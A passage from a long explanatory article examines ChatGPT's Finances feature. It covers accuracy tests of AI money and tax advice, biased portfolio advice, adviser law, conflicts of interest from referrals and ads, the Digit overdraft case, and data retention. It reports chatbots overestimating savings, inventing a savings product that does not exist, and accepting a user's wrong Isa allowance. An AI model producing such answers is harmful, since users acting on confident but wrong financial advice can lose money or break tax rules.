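The limits on dining, shopping and transportation would save about $190 a month, but ChatGPT estimated $550. A $450 limit on dining would save $200 a month only if the user were now spending $650, but the average was $503. ChatGPT's estimates for dining and shopping would be about right if the spending had covered two and a half months, so it may have divided by the wrong number of months. It may also have compared the limits with an unusually expensive month, since it warned that shopping could reach $500 to $700, but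 the user can't expect to save that much every month.

The five savings do add up to $705, so a user who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. ChatGPT then advised automatically moving $500 a month into savings. A user who kept to every limit would still need another $150 to $260 a month to cover that transfer. Someone on that salary may have that much to spare, but someone with little in their checking account could overdraw it.

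This single published example can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake, and OpenAI may have invented the account data or edited the answer. It is still a little worrying that the error appeared in an answer OpenAI chose for advertising the feature.

### Facts and rules

In 2026, the British consumer organization Which? asked five free AI tools 15 common money questions. Its researchers marked every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, including accuracy. Google's Gemini had the highest accuracy score, 67%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity had the lowest, 58%. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct, so ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 out of 20 for accuracy.

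The tools did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as the value of the state pension. When the researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended a product that didn't exist. It also referred someone with a lost pension to an advice service that had closed. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

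Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own testing with web search turned on. Google's objection is fair about the ranking, because each question is worth almost seven percentage points and one or two very bad answers could account for the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini. But the invented savings product is a serious mistake regardless of the number of questions.

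Which? had run a larger test in September 2025, with 40 questions on money, consumer rights and other subjects, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* One question, about how to invest the annual allowance for an Isa (a British tax-free savings account), deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax rules. Users make mistakes like this by accident, so a chatbot that doesn't correct them is risky even if it can give the right figure when asked.

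Saturn, a financial technology firm with a commercial interest in the subject, got a much worse result. It found that AI models answered financial questions wrongly 57% of the time on average, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Randall (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the models "failed to correctly answer", which could include incomplete answers as well as false ones. The percentage also depends on how hard the questions were, so it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

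Tax is easier to test because a return has a correct result. In July 2025, the tax software company Column Tax gave leading models all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple US tax returns. The best model calculated fewer than a third of them correctly, according to *TaxCalcBench* (2025). The models used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who qualified for tax breaks.

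Those models are long out of date, and newer ones do much better. Columbia University's DAPLab tested nine models on a harder version of the task, in which the model had to get some of the facts from a simulated taxpayer who answered only the exact question asked. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result in 81.8% of cases and filled in 91.9% of the checked entries correctly, the highest rate of the nine. A high average can still leave errors in a large share of the returns. Claude Opus 5.5, which most often got every checked entry right, did so in only 64.0% of cases.

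Tax questions also remain difficult. In Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), the leading model on September 1 answered 80.38% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered 76.17%. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in May the strongest models were nearly perfect on many personal finance topics. But on income tax planning, closed models scored from 40% to 100%, and models that anyone can download scored from 10% to 30%.

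### Is the general advice sound?

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues tested what would happen if people followed an LLM's advice for their whole lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing, and kept the messages of 952. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22. For each simulated year, they took a message from a respondent in a similar position, inserted the simulated person's age, income and savings, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulation added random changes in pay, employment and investment returns.

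The advice was mostly good by the standards of life cycle theory, the economic theory of how people should spread spending and saving over a lifetime. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Most of their risky investments were in diversified funds, and they moved gradually out of stocks after about 45. Many of the real respondents had saved very little, so following the advice would probably have helped them.

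GPT-5.2 was weaker when circumstances changed. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also advised retirees to spend too little of their wealth. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The study left out housing, insurance and borrowing, which are among the decisions people most need help with.

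Some of the weaknesses came from questions that lacked detail. Respondents described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers supplied a fuller description and asked for lifetime planning, GPT-5.2 relied less on rules of thumb and spread spending more evenly. Finances may therefore give better advice than an ordinary chat simply because it has access to a user's balances.

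The magazine Kiplinger compared chatbots with certified planners and reached a similar view. In *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, Taylor (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave sound guidance but frequently fell short on personal circumstances and emotions. The comparison used only five challenges, which is too few to support a general conclusion.

### Does it suit the person?

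An adviser choosing someone's investments should consider their age, income, savings and plans, as well as how much risk they say they are willing to take. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models did this. They invented 1,000 clients and had four models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, which showed how much each detail affected the portfolios.

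To measure how far the models relied on a few details, Ross and Lo squared each detail's share of the weight and added the squares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

FC stands for feature concentration, and s₁ to sₖ are the k details' shares of the total weight, which add up to 1. FC is 1 if one detail has all the weight and 1/k if all the details have equal weight. If stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight and age the other 12%, FC would be 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its stock recommendations.

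Risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight in most of the models, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly, so newer models may be improving. OpenAI has since replaced all four models.

A client's stated risk tolerance is also less reliable than it looks. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. There were four possible answers, and in 41% of households the person chose a different one the second time. For 800 of the households, the researchers gave seven recent models each answer in turn and kept the other facts fixed.

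For households whose answer had changed, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommended share of stocks by an average of 32.2 percentage points. On savings of $50,000, that is a difference of about $16,000. When the researchers repeated the same request, the recommendation changed by only 1.0 point. The model's advice therefore depended heavily on an answer that people don't give consistently.

The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons. But the models' advice changed by similar amounts when given answers from another study, which questioned people six months apart with no crisis in between. Human advisers also react to clients' answers to the same question, but Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which an LLM reacted about three times as strongly.

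The advice also depends on which chatbot is used. Researchers at Bond University in Australia asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for each of 1,000 invented clients, and repeated the test five times. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made the same choice all five times for 89.2% of clients, but that all three models agreed on only 72.9%. A user who gets the same answer from ChatGPT several times has therefore learned very little about whether another adviser would agree. The disagreement doesn't show that any of the models was wrong, since reasonable human advisers disagree too.

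### Differences by sex, race and wealth

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a lower share of stocks in response to women's messages than to men's. About two-thirds of the difference came from what the men and women wrote. The rest came from gender labels. GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of stocks when the researchers added a phrase such as "I am a man" to a message than when they labeled the same message as a woman's. Labels for race made almost no difference.

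The Bond University researchers found no detectable effect of sex or ethnicity on GPT-5.5's choices, although they couldn't rule out a small one. The difference may arise because each invented client came with a stated risk tolerance, goal and timescale, whereas real people leave out details that a model may fill in with assumptions about men and women. Gemini recommended slightly more cautious portfolios to non-white clients, and Claude recommended slightly less cautious ones to women.

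Other studies found wider differences. Quartz (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Georgia tested seven AI tools on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investments, and the advice sometimes varied with the person's race or sex. The advice wasn't necessarily incorrect, according to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* In India, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that men received more advice about trusts and long-term investments, while women more often received short-term plans for budgeting and saving.

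Poorer households also got less stable advice in the study by Bakshi and colleagues. The recommended stock share moved by an average of 17.1 points for the least wealthy third and 11.2 points for the wealthiest third. Age explained most of that gap, because the poorer households were younger and the models changed their advice more for younger people.

### Would calculation by code help?

Hiro's approach would have prevented the mistake in OpenAI's savings plan. A program that divided the dining total by the right number of months and subtracted the proposed limit would have returned a saving of $53 every time. But the code would need to do the whole calculation, because if it only added up the LLM's five estimates, it would also return $705.

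Code can also catch some factual errors. Hiro's engine applied legal limits on retirement contributions, and a British version with the £20,000 Isa allowance built in could have rejected a figure of £25,000. An engine could also use the right tax table each time if somebody kept the tables current. That would prevent many of the mistakes Column Tax found, but it wouldn't supply facts the user hasn't mentioned. Columbia's models had tools for working on the tax return but still had to identify missing information. An engine could require answers to some questions, as tax software does, but it can't anticipate every personal circumstance that matters.

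A long-range forecast would help with some poor assumptions by showing their long-term effects. If a retiree followed GPT-5.2's advice to spend very little, Hiro's 45-year projection could show a large sum left unspent at the end. The retiree would still have to decide whether to leave that money to their children.

Code would help much less with advice that doesn't suit the person. GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost the same recommendation each time it received the same facts, so code could remove little inconsistency. If a fixed formula converted the client's risk answer into a portfolio, changing that answer could still change the portfolio just as much.

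Asking a follow-up question worked much better. In a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, a one-level change from a client's earlier answer moved the models' advice by 33.5 points on average. The shift fell to 1.9 points when the adviser asked about the difference and the client said they had picked the wrong statement. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models still adjusted their advice. Simply warning the models that such answers were unreliable had the side effect of raising the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for people who had refused any risk.

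Real clients express themselves less clearly than scripted ones, so a follow-up question would probably help less with them. Hiro's engine addressed only some of the types of error found in these studies, mainly those in arithmetic and tax rules.

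## Who answers for the advice, and what happens to the data?

A person who loses money by following ChatGPT's financial advice will probably bear the loss. On its help page for Finances, OpenAI makes users responsible for their own decisions. It also denies that ChatGPT acts as any kind of licensed adviser or as a fiduciary, which has a legal duty to put the client's interests before its own. But a disclaimer doesn't protect a company if adviser law covers what it does, and ChatGPT now does some of what advisers do.

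### When the law treats someone as an adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a person or company is an investment adviser if it gives advice about securities, does so as a business and receives compensation for it. Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds. Large advisers generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and small ones with a state.

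Whether ChatGPT gives advice about securities depends on the question. Asking whether to sell Apple shares and buy an index fund is a question about securities, but asking whether to pay off a credit card or a car loan first is about debts, which the Act doesn't cover. OpenAI evidently expects conversations about investments, since Finances displays users' holdings and the company suggests asking how a portfolio is allocated.

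In 1987 guidance, the SEC's staff said a firm can be in the business of giving advice even if that isn't its main activity, as long as it gives specific advice about securities more than rarely. With so many users, ChatGPT almost certainly does. The staff also counted any economic benefit as compensation, even without a separate fee. A Plus or Pro subscription could therefore count, although it also pays for help with emails and code. Free users are a harder case, because a court would have to accept that the money OpenAI earns from showing them ads is compensation for investment advice.

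The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and magazines. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his registration as an adviser. He won because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice. To qualify, a publication must be impersonal, contain genuine commentary instead of promotion, and come out regularly, not just when the market moves.

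The publisher exclusion fits Finances badly because an answer based on someone's own accounts is less like a magazine article than an ordinary ChatGPT explanation of index funds is. OpenAI's launch announcement also promoted Finances as making guidance "more personal and complete". OpenAI has other arguments, including that it sells general-purpose software, that the user decides what to ask, and that most answers are about spending. A court could accept them, but some answers to paying subscribers look like investment advice under the Act.

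A company that offers financial advice through AI can register with the SEC. Fox Business' *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC* describes PortfolioPilot, a ChatGPT-driven service that registered through its parent company, Global Predictions. The headline is misleading because the company, not the software, holds the registration and owes the fiduciary duty, and because companies offering automated investment services had registered years earlier. In March 2024, the SEC fined Global Predictions $175,000 over its marketing, including its claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

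It is unclear whether Hiro had registered as an adviser. Reports of its sale don't mention registration, but anyone can check the SEC's public database, which lists former advisers as well as current ones. Hiro could have argued that it didn't need to register because its app was free and mostly forecast a household's wealth. That argument would have weakened in 2026, when Ethan Bloch planned to charge for the app and add portfolio allocation.

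### What fiduciary duty would add

An investment adviser owes clients duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires understanding a client's situation well enough to give suitable advice. An adviser who recommends stocks without asking when the client needs the money could fail that duty if the client is about to buy a house. The duty of loyalty requires avoiding conflicts of interest, or disclosing them clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. *AI Compliance Tips for Investment Advisers*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, recommends that advisers check AI tools for bias before using them, since a biased tool could create a conflict they must disclose.

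The Act voids any term that waives these client protections, so if OpenAI were an adviser, its disclaimer would not remove the duty.

However, clients can recover very little by suing under the Act. In 1979, the Supreme Court decided in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* that clients could cancel the contract and get their fees back, but could not claim damages for their losses. A free ChatGPT user has no fees to get back. Clients of human advisers usually turn to state law or arbitration instead, and the SEC may also act against the adviser.

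OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use also capped its liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. OpenAI may have changed the terms since. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer about a retirement account had cost them $10,000.

OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 also barred people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a license, unless a licensed professional was involved. The rule was aimed at users, such as someone who sells ChatGPT's answers as legal advice, so it fits awkwardly with a product in which ChatGPT itself discusses a user's investments.

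Regulators have been clearer about firms that are already registered. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, have said these firms' obligations stay the same when they use generative AI. It adds that companies offering AI agents for investing need to consider whether they must register. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, said in February that liability concerns were slowing the adoption of AI, but that these challenges "should not be insurmountable".

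If a registered adviser asks ChatGPT which fund a client should buy and passes on the answer, the adviser is responsible for that advice. But nobody may be responsible if the client asks ChatGPT directly and gets the same answer.

### Does AI need to be able to suffer consequences?

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, thinks this lack of responsibility is the main problem with AI advice. According to Banking Dive, he told CNBC that AI clearly has the financial expertise but no fiduciary duty. In his view, an AI system that gets something wrong can't "suffer consequences" as fully as a human adviser can.

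Lo may overestimate the models' expertise. His own study with Ross found that several of OpenAI's models gave a client's income very little weight when choosing investments, and other tests found frequent errors in tax calculations. A fiduciary duty would give a company a reason to fix such problems, but wouldn't by itself improve the model.

He is right that a model can't lose its license or its savings, but the company that sells it can pay fines and damages, as companies that sell automated investment services already can under adviser law. Whether the company faces those consequences depends on who has to register and what customers can claim, and Congress or the SEC could change both without changing the AI.

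Human advisers also face fewer consequences than the comparison implies. Many people who call themselves financial advisers are brokers or insurance agents, who don't always owe a full fiduciary duty. Brokers must follow a "best interest" rule when they recommend securities to ordinary customers, but they generally don't have to monitor the account afterward.

A more practical reply to Lo is that most households have no adviser at all. For someone who can't afford $3,000 for a financial plan, the alternative to ChatGPT may be a web search, a relative or nothing. The simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that many people with little saved would do better by following a chatbot's advice. This is a good argument for letting people use ChatGPT, but not for leaving them without a remedy, since people with little saved are also the least able to absorb a loss from a bad answer.

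### Referrals and advertising

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help people act on its advice, for example by applying through Intuit for a credit card that ChatGPT has recommended. Intuit's Credit Karma earns much of its revenue from lenders that pay when a member takes one of their products.

Suppose one card would save a user $150 a year and pays no referral fee, while another would save $90 a year and pays a $200 referral fee. Whoever receives the fee earns more by recommending the worse card. A fiduciary would have to tell the client about the fee. As far as is known, OpenAI hasn't said whether it would receive a share of such fees.

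Even advice to cancel subscriptions involves a small conflict of interest. OpenAI's sample savings plan suggested dropping one or two, and many users pay $20 a month for ChatGPT itself. A good adviser would include ChatGPT among the subscriptions to consider canceling.

Advertising creates a larger conflict for users of the free and Go versions, who see ads. The ad program began on February 9, 2026, and reached $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to PPC Land. OpenAI disclosed in an April 30 update to its US privacy policy that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners for targeting. OpenAI has not announced that it will use data from linked accounts this way, but PPC Land noted that the company didn't address the question in its launch announcement for Finances.

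A bank balance would be valuable to advertisers. A lender could offer a loan to someone whose account runs low a week before payday, when they are most likely to accept a bad rate. OpenAI's mid-2026 restrictions on financial advertisers would prevent the most obvious abuse, but OpenAI can change them at any time.

In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts like this in the software they use to guide investors. It has since withdrawn its AI-focused proposals, according to the compliance consultancy InnReg. The rule would have applied only to registered firms, so it would have covered OpenAI only if OpenAI had to register.

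### What happened to Digit

Digit, Bloch's earlier company, is a useful precedent because a regulator held it responsible for its promises about an algorithm. On August 10, 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order against the savings app, which Oportun owned by then. According to the findings summarized in the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, Digit told customers that its automatic savings tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and promised to reimburse any overdraft fees, but the tool routinely caused overdrafts and Digit did not always reimburse the fees.

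Digit had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017, according to *Algorithmic Action* (2022), an article by the credit union trade group NAFCU that quotes the order at length. Digit's internal policy was to reimburse each customer for no more than two overdrafts. It also refused to reimburse customers who had disconnected their bank account or canceled their subscription because of an overdraft.

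The CFPB also found that Digit had kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after promising in 2017 not to. The order required Digit to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused. Oportun said this came to about $35 each for 1,947 customers, Banking Dive reported. Digit also had to pay a $2.7 million penalty, about 40 times the customer payments, to the CFPB's victims relief fund.

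Digit neither admitted nor denied the findings, and Oportun said it disagreed with the CFPB but was happy to settle. It also said that fewer than 0.008% of Digit's transfers had caused an overdraft fee. *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022) reports a higher figure from the CFPB, which counted users rather than transfers and alleged that 1% to 2% of them had overdrafts because of the service.

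The two figures may describe much the same record. Digit moved money every two or three days, or about 146 times a year. At 0.008% per transfer, a customer's chance of an overdraft fee over a year would be:

146 × 0.008% ≈ 1.2%

Even a tiny error rate can therefore affect thousands of people when an app makes transfers for hundreds of thousands of customers. The same is true of a chatbot that answers large numbers of questions about money. According to Goodman and Tilley, the CFPB also alleged that Digit knew its algorithm sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate information, which is a risk for any product that copies data from banks.

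The violations in the CFPB's order were deceptive statements, although Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, said regulators must hold companies to account for "faulty algorithms". Digit would have been much harder to punish for deception if it had told customers that overdrafts sometimes happened and that it would pay for only two.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it doesn't guarantee them against losses. If someone followed its sample savings plan, set up the automatic $500 transfer and overdrew their account because the plan had overestimated the savings, they would suffer the same harm as a Digit customer. But they would have set up the transfer themselves, and OpenAI has not promised to pay the overdraft fee. A case like the one against Digit would need a more specific false claim by OpenAI.

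The CFPB could still step in, because federal consumer law covers companies that advise people on their individual finances, including their debts. That could include budgeting answers that adviser law doesn't cover. But the agency has become much less active. American Banker's *CFPB drops enforcement actions against two more lenders* reports that the agency ended four companies' consent orders, including Apple's, on one day in September 2025, and that employees said it was gradually closing all its pending orders and investigations. Digit's order was to last five years, until August 2027, unless the CFPB ended it early.

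States may be more willing to act. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, and one of its main concerns was the collection of users' data, including financial data, according to PPC Land. That complaint is about privacy, not bad financial advice.

### What happens to one purchase

Hiro promised never to train AI models on its users' data and to delete their data after it closed. OpenAI lets users choose whether it can train on their conversations in Finances, through the same setting that covers the rest of ChatGPT. That setting has been on by default for consumer plans, so someone who has never looked at it may be allowing OpenAI to train on a conversation about their debts. OpenAI explains this rule only for conversations, so it is less clear what happens to account records that never come up in one.

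Suppose someone spends $64 at a pharmacy on October 5 and links the card to ChatGPT on October 10. The bank already has a record of the purchase. Plaid obtains a copy and passes it to OpenAI, which stores its own copy so that ChatGPT can categorize the purchase and show it on the dashboard.

On October 12, the user asks how much they spend on their health. ChatGPT lists the $64 purchase in its answer, so the conversation contains another copy of that record. The user adds that they will need the same medicine every month, and ChatGPT saves this as a financial memory. The memory may not mention the pharmacy or the exact price, but it reveals more about the person than the original record did.

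The user disconnects the card on November 1. OpenAI says that it deletes the synced data within 30 days, and that Plaid deletes the data associated with the ChatGPT connection in the same period. Plaid may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. The table shows what remains after December 1.

| Copy of the purchase | Status after December 1 | How the user can remove it |
|---|---|---|
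| The bank's own record | Remains | Usually can't; the bank keeps it for its own purposes |
| Plaid's copy for ChatGPT | Deleted, with possible legal exceptions | Disconnect the account |
| Plaid's copy for another app, if there is one | Remains | Use Plaid's own privacy tools |
| OpenAI's synced copy | Deleted | Disconnect the account |
| The conversation | Remains | Delete the conversation |
| The financial memory | Remains | Delete it from the Finances page |
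| Anything a model learned from the conversation | Remains, if OpenAI used it for training | No simple way |

Archiving the conversation would not help, because an archived chat stays in the account along with any data from connected apps that it mentions, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. If the user deletes the chat on December 5, OpenAI should remove it within 30 days, by January 4. *Deleting your ChatGPT account* gives the same limit but makes an exception for chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's identity.

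A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. Hiro's users faced a similar legal uncertainty, since a court could have ordered Hiro to keep their data despite its privacy promise.

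Temporary chats can't read linked accounts, don't appear in the user's history and don't create memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether these chats can use existing memories. The Finances help page says temporary chats don't use memories for personalization, while *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says personalized temporary chats can. A cautious user can turn personalization off before starting.

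When a user uploads a tax document during a Tax Checkup, OpenAI aims to remove Social Security numbers before the information reaches the model. This protection doesn't cover documents uploaded earlier or in another conversation. Deleting the document doesn't delete the tax estimate.

### The unsettled rule on bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives Americans a right to electronic data about their accounts. The CFPB's rules for this section, finalized in October 2024, require banks to share the data for free with apps that customers authorize. Those apps must accept obligations on how they collect, use and keep the data, according to the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights*.

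Under the 2024 rule, an app like Finances could use customers' data only as reasonably necessary for the service they requested, which doesn't include targeted advertising. Customers would also have to renew permission every year. The rule covers credit cards and ordinary bank accounts but not most investment accounts, so even if fully in force, it would protect only some of the data ChatGPT can see.

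The rule still exists, but the CFPB can't enforce it. A federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement in October 2025, finding that the CFPB had probably exceeded its authority, and the appeal is on hold while the agency rewrites the rule. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) notes that the first deadline for large banks, April 1, 2026, passed without enforcement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) adds that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves.

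By early August, the CFPB had sent a proposed replacement rule to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews normally take no more than 90 days, but the proposal does not appear to have been published by early December. In June, Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for access after a set number of free requests. Finances syncs accounts automatically, so it could use up the free requests quickly, and OpenAI or Plaid would then have to absorb the cost or pass it on.

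New York legislators have proposed a state version that would keep data access free, extend it to all consumer financial products and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would limit data collection to what companies reasonably need and require them to disclose more about their use of AI, but it would override state privacy laws for the institutions it covers. For now, banks and companies such as Plaid are setting the terms of access in private contracts that their customers have no part in negotiating.
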